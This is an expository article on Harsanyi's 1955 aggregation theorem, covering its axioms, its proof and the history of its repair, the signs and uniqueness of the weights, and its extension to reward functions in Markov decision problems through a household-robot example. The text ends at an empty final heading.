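# Harsanyi's aggregation theorem and its extension to reward functions in sequential decision problems

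## Background: lotteries, utilities and rewards over time

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, published by the economist John Harsanyi in 1955, is a result in economics and ethics about how to combine several people's preferences into one ranking. Computer scientists have since applied it to agents that act on behalf of more than one person. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of a household robot that serves Alice and her husband Bob. Suppose Alice wants the kitchen cleaned tonight, Bob wants a hot dinner, and there is time for only one of the two. To choose, the robot needs a single objective to maximise that takes both people's preferences into account.

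Harsanyi's answer was a weighted sum of the two people's utilities. It depends on assumptions about how people rank risky options, and on a condition that links the common ranking to theirs. The robot adds a difficulty because it acts repeatedly, and each action changes what it can do next. Computer scientists describe such choices using states, policies and rewards.

### Lotteries and the four axioms

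Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, treats an outcome as a state of affairs specific enough to determine everything that matters to anyone's well-being. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. People mostly choose between lotteries. In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) give the example of someone who thinks rain and sunshine are equally likely and leaves the umbrella at home, which amounts to choosing an even chance of getting wet. They call such an option a prospect.

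A ranking of outcomes is not always enough for the robot to choose between options when chance is involved. Suppose Alice likes bananas best, then strawberries, then apples, and coconuts least. Her ranking doesn't determine whether the robot should bring her a strawberry or toss a coin between a banana and a coconut, because it doesn't show how much she likes each fruit. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) uses an abstract version of this example to explain why utility theory starts from preferences over lotteries.

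John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded that theory in the 1940s, put four conditions on such preferences. The notation $pA+(1-p)C$ means the lottery that yields $A$ with probability $p$ and $C$ otherwise.

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, a person finds at least one to be at least as good as the other. Alice may prefer an apple to a pear or be indifferent between them, but she cannot have no view.
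- Transitivity: if $A$ is at least as good as $B$, and $B$ as $C$, then $A$ is at least as good as $C$. Since Alice puts bananas above strawberries and strawberries above apples, she puts bananas above apples.
- Independence: $A$ is at least as good as $B$ exactly when $pA+(1-p)C$ is at least as good as $pB+(1-p)C$, for any $p$ strictly between 0 and 1. If Alice prefers a strawberry to an apple, she also prefers "strawberry on heads, coconut on tails" to "apple on heads, coconut on tails".
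- Continuity: if $A$ is at least as good as $B$, and $B$ as $C$, then for some $p$ the lottery $pA+(1-p)C$ is exactly as good as $B$. There is some chance of a banana, with a coconut otherwise, that Alice would swap for a sure strawberry and not mind.

Philosophers and economists have argued mostly about completeness and independence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Decision Theory*, many philosophers think that rationality constrains the judgments people hold but does not require them to hold any. Most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in requiring only that the gaps in a person's preferences can be filled without violating the other requirements. That seems a fair standard for Alice, but it is less helpful for a robot that has to act tonight, because someone still has to fill the gaps.

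Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) recall in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that economists at first thought independence an unlikely axiom. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend it by splitting the lottery into two stages, so that the coin has already landed but nobody has looked at it. If it shows tails, Alice gets a coconut whatever she chose. If it shows heads, she gets a strawberry or an apple, and she prefers the strawberry. So she loses nothing by choosing the strawberry coin, and she may gain. The argument works for anyone who cares only about what they end up with. A person who also cares about what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way can reject the axiom, and it's hard to call that a logical error.

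### From preferences to numbers

A person's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function $u$, assigning a number to each outcome, such that the person ranks lotteries by the expected value of $u$:

$$u(L)=\sum_x p(x)\,u(x),$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability that lottery $L$ gives to outcome $x$. This is the expected-utility theorem, and $u$ is the person's vNM utility, after the initials of its discoverers.

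The proof constructs the utilities. Alice's favourite fruit, the banana, gets utility 1 and the coconut gets 0. A strawberry's utility is the chance of a banana, with a coconut otherwise, that she finds exactly as good as a sure strawberry. If that chance is 60%, strawberries get 0.6. If the matching chance for an apple is 20%, apples get 0.2. Suppose she now faces an even chance of a strawberry or an apple. By independence, she can swap each fruit for the banana-coconut lottery that matches it. Her overall chance of a banana is then half of 60% plus half of 20%, or 40%, so the mixed lottery has utility 0.4, the average of 0.6 and 0.2. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk build their scale the same way, and they remark that its averaging property is not mysterious, since it comes from substituting equivalents and then multiplying out the probabilities.

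The choice of 1 and 0 for the end points was free. Multiply every number by 40 and add 10:

| Prospect | First scale | Second scale |
|---|---|---|
| Banana | 1.0 | 50 |
| Strawberry | 0.6 | 34 |
| Even chance of strawberry or apple | 0.4 | 26 |
| Apple | 0.2 | 18 |
| Coconut | 0.0 | 10 |

The second scale ranks every lottery as the first does, and the utility of the even chance is still the average, since 26 is halfway between 34 and 18. A strawberry has three times the utility of an apple on the first scale and less than twice on the second, so that ratio means nothing. Ratios of differences are meaningful because they are the same on both scales. For example, the step from apple to strawberry is as large as the step from strawberry to banana on each scale.

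Only positive affine transformations, which multiply utilities by a positive number and add a constant, always preserve the ranking of lotteries by expected utility. Squaring Alice's utilities keeps the fruits in order, but it gives a sure strawberry a score of 0.36, while the lottery with a 60% chance of a banana still has an expected score of 0.6, even though Alice is indifferent between the two.

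The arbitrary unit of a utility scale causes no problem when Alice is the only person, but it matters once we add her utilities to Bob's, because his scale has its own arbitrary unit. Suppose one shopping basket is better than another by 0.4 on Alice's scale and worse by 0.3 on Bob's. Its total is then higher by 0.1. If we double all of Bob's numbers, they represent his preferences equally well, but the basket's total is now lower by 0.2. Each person's preferences over lotteries therefore do not determine how much weight that person's utilities should get in the total.

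### Two ways to respect unanimity

The aggregate preference is the single ranking that someone, here the robot's designer, forms from the individual preferences. Economists usually relate it to those preferences through a condition named after Vilfredo Pareto. Two versions of this condition matter for Harsanyi's theorem.

Pareto indifference: if every individual is indifferent between two prospects, so is the aggregate preference.

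Under strong Pareto, if everyone finds one prospect at least as good as another, the aggregate ranks it at least as high. If someone also strictly prefers it, the aggregate ranks it strictly higher.

Strong Pareto implies Pareto indifference. If everyone is indifferent between two prospects, each is at least as good as the other for everyone, so the aggregate must rank each at least as high as the other. The converse is false. Suppose a robot ignores Bob and ranks every pair of prospects the opposite way from Alice. Whenever Alice and Bob are both indifferent, the robot is too, so it satisfies Pareto indifference. But it violates strong Pareto if Alice prefers one prospect to another and Bob is indifferent between them, because the robot ranks Alice's preferred prospect lower.

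Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report that Harsanyi used the weaker, indifference version in 1955 and suggested the strong one in a footnote. d'Aspremont and Mongin (2008), in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, consider the weaker version defective because it allows one person's welfare to count for nothing or against the total. Pitis chooses the weaker version for nearly the same reason, wanting the aggregate to be free to go against a sociopath's preference when everyone else is indifferent. Which version is right seems to depend on whether someone has screened the preferences before they are aggregated.

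Even the weak version is restrictive, because it applies to prospects before anyone knows how they turn out. Suppose that Alice and Bob each care only about their own fruit, and a robot chooses between two plans. Under the first, it tosses a coin to decide whether both get a fruit they like or both get a coconut. Under the second, the coin decides which of them gets the good fruit and which gets the coconut. Each person has an even chance of a good fruit under either plan and is indifferent between the plans, so the aggregate must be indifferent as well. Anyone who thinks it matters that the two end up equal has to give up Pareto indifference for risky prospects.

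### States, policies and rewards

The fruit problem ends when the fruit arrives. In reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from numerical rewards, the standard model for a problem that continues is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor. For the robot, a state might record whether the kitchen is dirty and how much charge the battery holds, and the actions might be to clean, cook or recharge. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state given the current state and action. The reward function $R(s,a)$ assigns a number to taking action $a$ in state $s$. To compare value one step later with value now, one multiplies the later value by the discount factor $\gamma$, which is usually between 0 and 1.

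Definitions vary slightly. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) also lets the reward depend on the next state, and introduces discounting only when it defines the performance measure. Averaging over the possible next states turns such a reward into one that depends only on the current state and action.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A stationary policy looks only at the current state and returns an action, or a probability for each action. More general policies may look at the whole history. Following a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions, and the return of a trajectory is the discounted sum of the rewards along it. The value of a policy $\pi$ from state $s$ is the expected return:

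$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big].$$

Take a stream that Pitis uses, a reward of 0.3 at every step forever with a discount factor of 0.9. The return is

0.3 + 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.9² × 0.3 + … = 0.3 + 0.27 + 0.243 + …

The first ten terms add up to about 1.95 and the first thirty to about 2.87. Let $V$ be the total of all the terms. After the first reward, the same stream begins again one step later, so $V = 0.3 + 0.9V$, which gives $V = 3.0$. With a discount factor of 0.5, the same stream is worth only 0.6, so two people who agree about every reward can still value the future very differently.

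Nothing in that stream is random, so its value equals its return. If the robot instead had a 50% chance of breaking down at the start and earning nothing, the return would be either 3.0 or 0, and the value would be 1.5.

The rewards in an MDP are Markovian, which means that they depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. Whether a reward is Markovian therefore depends on how the state is described. For example, a reward for watering the plant only if the robot did not water it yesterday is Markovian only if the state records whether it did. Bowling and colleagues point out that, without the Markovian restriction, anyone with a vNM utility over histories can define the reward for each new event as the change in utility when that event is added to the history. But an agent may need to remember the whole history to compute such a reward.

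### Keeping to a plan

Dynamic consistency requires today's ranking of plans for tomorrow to agree with tomorrow's ranking of the same plans. Alice violates it if on Monday she wants the robot to clean on Tuesday, but on Tuesday she wants it to do something else, although she has learned nothing new. Pitis (2019) formalizes this requirement in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*. Let $s$ be today's state, $a$ today's action, and $\Pi$ and $\Omega$ two policies for everything afterwards. Then the agent prefers "$a$, then $\Pi$" to "$a$, then $\Omega$" today exactly when it prefers $\Pi$ to $\Omega$ from the distribution of states that $a$ leads to.

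An ordinary MDP with a positive discount factor $\gamma$ meets the condition. The value of "$a$, then $\Pi$" is $R(s,a)$ plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of $\Pi$ from the next state. If two plans both start with $a$, the reward term is the same for both, and multiplying by a positive $\gamma$ cannot reverse their order.

Pitis requires an agent's preferences today to agree with its preferences tomorrow, before it learns the next state. Suppose the kitchen is equally likely to be dirty or clean tomorrow. A plan to scrub it regardless is worth 10 if it's dirty and 0 if it's clean, and a plan to cook regardless is worth 4 either way. Scrubbing is worth 5 on average and cooking is worth 4, so a consistent agent prefers scrubbing today and still prefers it tomorrow before seeing the kitchen. If it then finds the kitchen clean, it can prefer cooking without being inconsistent. *History-Dependent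 Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives a state-by-state version of the condition: if one plan is at least as good as another in every possible next state, it must be at least as good today. This version doesn't settle the kitchen case, because neither plan is at least as good as the other in both states.

### Finished outcomes and unfolding futures

Harsanyi's individuals rank lotteries over final outcomes, each of which includes everything anyone cares about. In an MDP, chance events alternate with the agent's actions, so it is less obvious what the vNM axioms should apply to. One option is to treat each trajectory as an outcome. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the resulting version of the vNM theorem, in which preferences over lotteries on finitely many trajectories satisfy the axioms exactly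 when the expected value of some function from trajectories to numbers represents them. Expected return also represents preferences over these lotteries, but has more structure. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), for instance, the return function ranks single trajectories, and its expectation ranks distributions over them.

Pitis objects to ranking bare trajectories. Suppose the robot carries a glass vase down the stairs without dropping it. This trajectory may be as good as one on which it took the lift if we judge by what happened, but not if we judge by what could have happened, and the trajectory alone doesn't settle which standard applies. Ranking bare policies doesn't work either, because whether a policy like "clean first" is good depends on whether the kitchen is dirty to begin with. Pitis therefore ranks pairs of a starting state and a policy. Each pair, called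 a "prospect" in an MDP, stands for the whole random future that follows. Because all of a prospect's uncertainty is still unresolved, Pitis compares it with the "temporal lotteries" that the economists David Kreps and Evan Porteus studied in 1978.

This approach sacrifices some realism. A robot in a dirty kitchen can choose between policies, but it never chooses whether to start in a dirty kitchen or a clean one. Yet the independence and continuity axioms apply to mixtures of any prospects, including those with different starting states. To give those comparisons meaning, Pitis has to imagine a choice made before the start, from behind a veil of ignorance.

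Randomness in a sequential problem can come from the environment or from the agent's own choice of action. If independence covers both, the value of a random choice is the average of the values of the actions, weighted by their probabilities. Many learning algorithms break this rule by adding an "entropy bonus", which is extra value for spreading choice over several actions. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) reconciles the bonus with independence by applying independence only to chance that the environment imposes. Being able to choose may be worth more than a fixed lottery with the same odds. On this account, the designer decides whether the agent should value its own ability to choose. Harsanyi did not need to separate the two kinds of randomness because a lottery over finished outcomes contains no later choices.

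## Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 and its proof

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, applied expected-utility theory both to each person's preferences over lotteries and to the preferences of whoever judges those lotteries on everyone's behalf. The only link he assumed between the two was Pareto indifference, which requires the judge to be indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is. This is enough to make social utility a weighted sum of individual utilities. The result is surprising because Pareto indifference applies only when everyone is indifferent between the two lotteries.

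### The statement

Let $u_1,\dots,u_n$ be vNM utilities for $n$ people, and let $W$, the social utility, be a vNM utility for the aggregate preference. Write $u_i(L)$ and $W(L)$ for the expected utilities of a lottery $L$. If the aggregate preference satisfies Pareto indifference, then there are weights $a_1,\dots,a_n$ and a constant $b$ such that, for every lottery $L$,

$$W(L)=a_1u_1(L)+\dots+a_nu_n(L)+b.$$

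Conversely, if $W$ has this form and everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, then every term on the right has the same value for both, and so does $W$. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015) therefore state the theorem as an equivalence in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*.

The constant $b$ changes the social utility of every lottery by the same amount, so it does not affect the ranking. The formula includes it because the zero points of utility scales are arbitrary. If 10 is added to all of Ann's utilities, $b$ falls by 10 times her weight and social utility is unchanged. Changes of unit are offset by the weights, so if Bob's utilities are doubled, his weight halves. The theorem therefore holds whichever scales people start with, and it does not assume that anyone can compare Ann's utility with Bob's. It also does not establish whether the weighted sum is a sum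 of well-being.

The weights can be any real numbers at this stage, including zero and negative ones.

### Four outcomes

Suppose Ann and Bob each get utility 1 from going to a concert and 0 from staying at home, whether or not the other goes. The table gives two candidates for the social utility.

| Outcome | Ann | Bob | First candidate | Second candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody goes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
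| Only Ann goes | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Only Bob goes | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both go | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Now compare two coin flips, as in the earlier fruit plans. One decides whether both go or nobody goes, and the other decides which of them goes alone. Ann and Bob are again indifferent, since each has an even chance of going under either flip. On the first candidate, the flip between "both" and "nobody" has an expected social utility of 1.5 and the other has only 1, which violates Pareto indifference. On the second candidate, each flip has an expected social utility of 1, and the condition holds.

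If Ann and Bob enjoyed concerts more with company, their own utilities for going together would be higher than 1. The extra social utility in the first candidate therefore has to come from something that neither of them cares about, such as a concern for equality that only the person doing the ranking has.

For the two flips to have equal expected social utility, the social utilities of "both" and "nobody" must have the same sum as those of "only Ann" and "only Bob". Ann's ticket therefore adds the same amount of social utility whether or not Bob goes, and that amount is Ann's weight. The second candidate gives both people a weight of 1. Social utilities of 0 for "nobody", 2 for "only Ann", 1 for "only Bob" and 3 for "both" would also satisfy the condition, with a weight of 2 for Ann and 1 for Bob.

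### The fruit argument

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use the same comparison of coin flips to derive the weighted sum when people's utilities can take values between 0 and 1. Suppose Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least. An apple has utility 0.7 for Ann, which means she finds it exactly as good as a 70% chance of a banana and a 30% chance of a coconut. A strawberry has utility 0.5 for Bob. How good is it socially to give Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry?

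We also fix the social scale by assigning social utility 1 to a banana for each of them and 0 to a coconut for each. Let $x$ be the unknown social utility of the apple and strawberry.

A fair coin decides the prizes. On heads Ann gets her apple and Bob his strawberry, and on tails both get coconuts. This lottery is worth $x/2$. In a second lottery, Ann gets an apple and Bob a coconut on heads, and Ann gets a coconut and Bob a strawberry on tails. Each person has the same chance of each prize in both lotteries, so by Pareto indifference the second is also worth $x/2$.

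The rearrangement helps because only one person at a time now gets anything better than a coconut. When Bob has a coconut for certain, he doesn't mind if someone swaps Ann's apple for her matching lottery, and neither does Ann. So "apple for Ann, coconut for Bob" is socially as good as a 70% chance of "banana for Ann, coconut for Bob", with coconuts for both otherwise. If a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob has social utility 0.6, then replacing the banana with an apple brings it down to 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. If a banana for Bob and a coconut for Ann has social utility 0.4, the outcome with a strawberry for Bob is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The rearranged flip is worth half of 0.42 plus half of 0.2, and so

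$$x = 0.6\times 0.7 + 0.4\times 0.5 = 0.62.$$

The weights 0.6 and 0.4 are the social utilities of the two outcomes in which one person gets a banana and the other a coconut. They must add up to 1 because the same argument, applied to the outcome in which both get bananas, must give the maximum social utility of 1. The argument explains why individual utilities are added. It places no other constraint on the weights, so it leaves open how much a banana for Ann matters compared with a banana for Bob.

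### The general proof

The fruit argument assumes that any fruit can be given to Ann together with any fruit to Bob. *Social Choice Theory in the Case of Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities* (Coulhon and Mongin, 1989) gives a proof that does not need this assumption. The proof is easiest to picture for two people, with each lottery plotted as a point in three dimensions. Ann's and Bob's expected utilities are the point's horizontal coordinates, and expected social utility is its height.

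**Step 1.** The points form a convex set, meaning that the set contains the line segment between any two of them. If $L$ and $M$ are lotteries, the mixture $\lambda L+(1-\lambda)M$ is also a lottery, and each of its expected utilities is $\lambda$ times that of $L$ plus $1-\lambda$ times that of $M$. Its point therefore lies on the segment between theirs and covers the whole segment as $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1.

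**Step 2.** Two lotteries stand above the same spot on the floor exactly when Ann and Bob are both indifferent between them. Pareto indifference requires such lotteries to have the same height. So there is one height above each spot, and social utility is a function $F$ of the individual utilities:

$$W(L)=F\big(u_1(L),\dots,u_n(L)\big).$$

The first candidate in the concert example fails here because its four outcomes are the corners of a solid tetrahedron, which extends from height 1 to height 1.5 above the middle of the floor. With the second candidate, all four corners lie on one tilted plane.

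**Step 3.** The function $F$ preserves mixtures. Let $x$ and $y$ be the lists of individual utilities for $L$ and $M$. The mixture of $L$ and $M$ has the list $\lambda x+(1-\lambda)y$, and its social utility is the average of theirs, because $W$ is a vNM utility. Hence

$$F(\lambda x+(1-\lambda)y)=\lambda F(x)+(1-\lambda)F(y).$$

In the picture, the surface contains the straight line between any two of its points, so it can't curve.

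**Step 4.** A function on a convex set that preserves mixtures is affine, which means that it is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. To prove this, choose a point $x_0$ inside the set, away from its edges, and measure everything from there by defining $G(y)=F(x_0+y)-F(x_0)$. Then $G(0)=0$. A point halfway between 0 and $y$ must have half of $y$'s value, and in general $G(ty)=tG(y)$ for any $t$ between 0 and 1. This makes it possible to extend $G$ to vectors that reach outside the set: shrink the vector until it fits, apply $G$, and scale the answer back up. Sums behave as well, because

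$$G(y+z)=2\,G\big(\tfrac12y+\tfrac12z\big)=G(y)+G(z).$$

A function with these properties is linear, so $G(y)=a_1y_1+\dots+a_ny_n$ for some numbers $a_i$. Moving the origin back adds the constant $b$, which completes the proof.

The proof needs Pareto indifference only in the second step, to show that social utility depends only on individual utilities. The rest of the proof relies on expected utility. The vNM utility of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes, so social utility must be an affine function of individual utilities.

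### The fault in Harsanyi's proof

Harsanyi's theorem is true, but his proof was faulty. Coulhon and Mongin find the 1955 argument too indefinite and locate a mistake in his 1977 version. He reasoned about negative multiples of utility vectors, which is valid only after the origin has been moved to a point inside the set, as in the fourth step above. If the origin is at a corner, where everyone has their worst outcome, the negative of a utility vector may not correspond to any lottery.

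Harsanyi's argument, like the fruit argument, also requires that any outcome for one person can occur together with any outcome for another. Harsanyi did not state this assumption at first. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report that Michael Resnik noticed the omission in 1983 and that Harsanyi made the assumption explicit only in 1992. They think it is harmless because ethical theory can consider situations that are merely logically possible. That is reasonable for ethics, but the assumption is harder to justify for a household robot, which cannot leave the same kitchen clean for Ann and dirty for Bob.

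The theorem holds without this assumption. D'Aspremont and Mongin credit Domotor (1979) and Border (1981) with showing this. In 1984 Fishburn gave a long proof by induction that covers any set of prospects in which mixing makes sense, whether or not the prospects are lotteries over a list of outcomes. Border published an elegant but less general proof in 1985. Coulhon and Mongin's proof is as general as Fishburn's and takes about a page. Hammond (1991), in *Harsanyi's utilitarian theorem*, offered another simplification, and De Meyer and Mongin (1995), in *A note on affine aggregation*, found a single geometric argument that also settles the signs of the weights.

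### How much the theorem rules out

Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem*, gives a variant of Hammond's proof that shows how much Pareto indifference requires in a particular case. Hänni treats each utility function on a finite set of outcomes as a list of numbers and looks for a change in the probabilities that leaves every individual indifferent. In the concert example, essentially the only such change is to make "nobody" and "both" more likely, and "only Ann" and "only Bob" less likely, all by the same amount. This leaves Ann's and Bob's chances of going unchanged.

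The proof finds this change by subtracting from the social utilities the closest weighted sum of individual utilities plus a constant. For the first candidate, 0, 1, 1, 3, the closest such sum is −0.25, 1.25, 1.25, 2.75, with a weight of 1.5 for each person. The remainder is 0.25, −0.25, −0.25, 0.25. The proof then starts from a lottery that gives all four outcomes equal probability and shifts the probabilities slightly in proportion to this remainder. The probabilities still add up to 1, and Ann's and Bob's expected utilities stay the same, but the expected social utility rises. Pareto indifference forbids this, and any nonzero remainder would allow it, so the remainder must be zero and the social utilities must be a weighted sum of individual utilities plus a constant.

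Now suppose the hall has only one free seat, so that "both go" is impossible. Three outcomes are left, with utilities (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1). Ann's expected utility is the probability that she goes, and Bob's is the probability that he goes. If Ann and Bob are both indifferent between two lotteries, each person's probability of going is the same in both lotteries, and so is the probability that nobody goes. The two lotteries are therefore identical, and Pareto indifference requires only that society be indifferent between a lottery and itself, which any ranking satisfies.

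With three outcomes, the theorem still holds but rules out no social utility function, because two weights and a constant are enough to match any three values. For example, social utilities of 0, −5 and 7 are a weighted sum with weights −5 and 7.

The same count works for larger groups. If no person's utility is a weighted sum of the others' plus a constant, Pareto indifference among $n$ people constrains the social utility only once there are at least $n+2$ outcomes, or 102 for a hundred people. There are often far more outcomes than this when they combine freely. If each of a hundred people may or may not get a ticket, there are $2^{100}$ outcomes, and Pareto indifference leaves only 101 numbers to choose in the social utility, the hundred weights and the constant. But if an agent can bring about only a handful of outcomes for a large group, it may satisfy Pareto indifference whatever its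 utility is. The fact that its utility is a weighted sum is then no evidence that its designer paid attention to anyone's preferences.

### The signs of the weights

Since Pareto indifference is silent about who gains when people aren't indifferent, it allows negative weights. Social utilities of 0, 1, −1 and 0 in the concert example satisfy it, with a weight of 1 for Ann and −1 for Bob, although they make it a bad thing for Bob to go. Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, sets out how stronger conditions restrict the signs:

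| Condition | Weights |
|---|---|
| Pareto indifference | Any sign |
| If everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does society | Zero or positive |
| Strong Pareto | Positive |

The middle condition excludes the spiteful weight of −1 but allows a weight of 0, which ignores Bob and gives social utilities of 0, 1, 0 and 1. Strong Pareto excludes both weights. Moving from "nobody goes" to "only Bob goes" is better for Bob and no worse for Ann, so it must raise social utility, and the increase equals Bob's weight.

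The part of strong Pareto that concerns strict preferences says that if an option is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else, society prefers it. This condition alone does not guarantee that society's preference is a weighted sum of individual preferences. De Meyer and Mongin show this with an example that amounts to the following. Ann wants the room warmer, Bob wants it cooler to exactly the same degree, and neither cares about the colour of the walls. Society ranks options by colour alone. Any change that is better for one of them is worse for the other, so the condition never applies and society cannot violate it. Yet a preference about colour is not a weighted sum of two preferences about temperature. Pareto indifference rules this society out, since Ann and Bob are both indifferent between two colours at the same temperature but society is not.

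De Meyer and Mongin also give a remedy that does not separately assume Pareto indifference. It is enough for everyone to strictly rank one pair of lotteries the same way. Given such a pair, the condition about strict preferences yields a weighted sum with positive weights. The still weaker condition that society must follow a strict preference shared by everyone yields weights that are nonnegative and not all zero.

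Negative weights can reappear when people's preferences are incomplete. If a person cannot compare some lotteries, Danan and colleagues represent that person's preferences with a set of utility functions. The person finds one lottery at least as good as another only if its expected utility is at least as high on every function in the set. Under Pareto indifference, social utility may then give one function in a person's set a positive weight and another a negative weight. In one of their two-person examples, social utility is the first person's utility, plus twice one of the second person's functions, minus the other. If society must also find one lottery at least as good as another whenever everyone does, the negative terms disappear, subject to a technical condition on the sets of functions. Going beyond Pareto indifference is therefore more important when preferences are incomplete.

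### When the weights are unique

Suppose there is a third concertgoer, Cat, whose utility is always half of Ann's plus half of Bob's, and that social utility is the sum of all three, with weights of 1, 1 and 1. Weights of 1.5, 1.5 and 0, or 2, 2 and −1, then give the same social utility. So there is no fact about whether Cat's preferences have positive, negative or zero weight in this society.

For given utility scales, the weights are unique exactly when no person's utility is a weighted sum of the others' plus a constant. Coulhon and Mongin prove that this is equivalent to independent prospects, the condition that for each person there are two lotteries between which that person has a preference and everyone else is indifferent. Ann and Bob satisfy it when they are the only two people, since each cares only about their own ticket. The condition fails when Cat is added, because Cat is indifferent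 whenever Ann and Bob both are.

Suppose there is no pair of lotteries between which Cat has a preference and everyone else is indifferent. Then Cat is indifferent whenever everyone else is, which is Pareto indifference with Cat in the place of society. By Harsanyi's theorem, Cat's utility must be a weighted sum of the others' utilities plus a constant.

When the weights are not unique, strong Pareto guarantees that at least one list of weights is positive, but not that every list is, as Cat's weight of −1 shows. De Meyer and Mongin proved in 1995 that such a positive list always exists. Coulhon and Mongin had thought in 1989 that some societies with overlapping preferences would have none.

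A society can remove the ambiguity by choosing a largest possible group of people with independent utilities and giving everybody else a weight of zero. Coulhon and Mongin find this unsatisfactory because there may be several such groups. Ann and Cat would serve as well as Ann and Bob, so it seems arbitrary to give Bob a weight of zero rather than Cat.

### Equal weights

Utilitarians have traditionally wanted equal weights, but neither Pareto indifference nor strong Pareto guarantees them. The natural extra condition is anonymity, under which it makes no difference which person has which utility function. However, anonymity compares one list of preferences with another in which, say, Ann and Bob have exchanged utility functions, so it has no meaning for the single fixed list in Harsanyi's theorem. Because the theorem covers only one list, it also allows the weights to change whenever someone's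 preferences change. Amartya Sen objected that a formula whose weights may depend on the utilities themselves is not yet utilitarianism.

Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, answers this objection by replacing the fixed list with a rule that turns any list of vNM utility functions into a social ranking. The ranking must satisfy the vNM axioms and Pareto indifference, and how it orders two prospects may depend only on the utilities that people assign to those two. If there are at least three outcomes, the same weights then apply to every list, and they are unique up to multiplication by a positive number. Strong Pareto makes these weights positive, and anonymity makes them equal. Under anonymity, a prospect with utilities 1 for Ann and 0 for Bob must be as good as one with 0 for Ann and 1 for Bob, so their weights must be equal.

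D'Aspremont and Mongin obtain equal weights from a smaller change. They keep everyone's preferences fixed and vary only the numbers that represent them. This is enough for anonymity to apply, because Ann's scale and Bob's can take on each other's values.

But equal weights mean little until someone has chosen the utility scales, because doubling all of Bob's utilities would still double his influence on the sum. Mongin proves that if the social ranking must stay the same whenever one person's scale changes on its own, then strong Pareto and his condition on pairs of prospects leave only dictatorship, in which one person's strict preferences always prevail. The equal weights that anonymity gives therefore rely on a comparison between people that their preferences over lotteries do not provide.

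If people's levels of well-being are comparable, that comparison can come from outcomes instead. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk assume that two outcomes are equally good when they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Write $U_A$ and $U_B$ for Ann's and Bob's utilities with their weights already included, so that social utility is the plain sum. Giving Ann level $w$ and Bob level $v$ must then be as good as the reverse:

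$$U_A(w)+U_B(v)=U_A(v)+U_B(w).$$

Rearranging gives $U_B(v)-U_A(v)=U_B(w)-U_A(w)$, so the gap between the two functions is the same at every level. A constant gap has no effect on any ranking. One utility function of well-being therefore serves for both people, and there is no need to exchange their preferences.

### The impartial observer of 1953

Harsanyi had already reached a weighted sum in *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking* (1953), by an argument that includes comparisons between people from the start. He imagined someone who ranks social arrangements without knowing who they will be, with an equal chance of being anyone. Mongin and Pivato (2016), in *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty*, note that the 1953 paper sketches this impartial-observer theorem in only a few lines. The theorem rests ethically on a principle of acceptance, whereas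 the 1955 theorem relies on Pareto (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2016). Under the acceptance principle, an observer who is going to take Ann's place, with Ann's tastes, must rank prospects for that case as Ann does. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk find nothing like this principle in the 1953 paper and trace its first, brief appearance to a footnote in 1955.

In the earlier example, the observer faces an even chance of being Ann with an apple or Bob with a strawberry. Suppose the observer assigns utility 0.9 to being Ann with a banana and 0.1 to being Ann with a coconut. Ann's own utility for an apple is 0.7, so being Ann with an apple is worth 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.66. Suppose also that being Bob with a banana is worth 0.6 and being Bob with a coconut is worth 0.2. Bob's own utility for a strawberry is 0.5, so being Bob with a strawberry is worth 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. The arrangement is worth the average,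 0.53.

Although the observer has an equal chance of being either person, Ann's utility counts for twice as much as Bob's when each is measured on its own scale, because the observer thinks that exchanging a coconut for a banana makes twice as much difference in Ann's place as in Bob's. The observer therefore needs preferences between being one person and being another. The 1955 theorem needs neither these preferences nor the imaginary lottery over identities, and uses only lotteries that Ann and Bob could actually face. Mongin quotes Harsanyi's later view that the 1955 theorem reveals less about the nature of morality but rests on much weaker philosophical assumptions, which he called "almost trivial".

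## Does the weighted sum establish utilitarianism?

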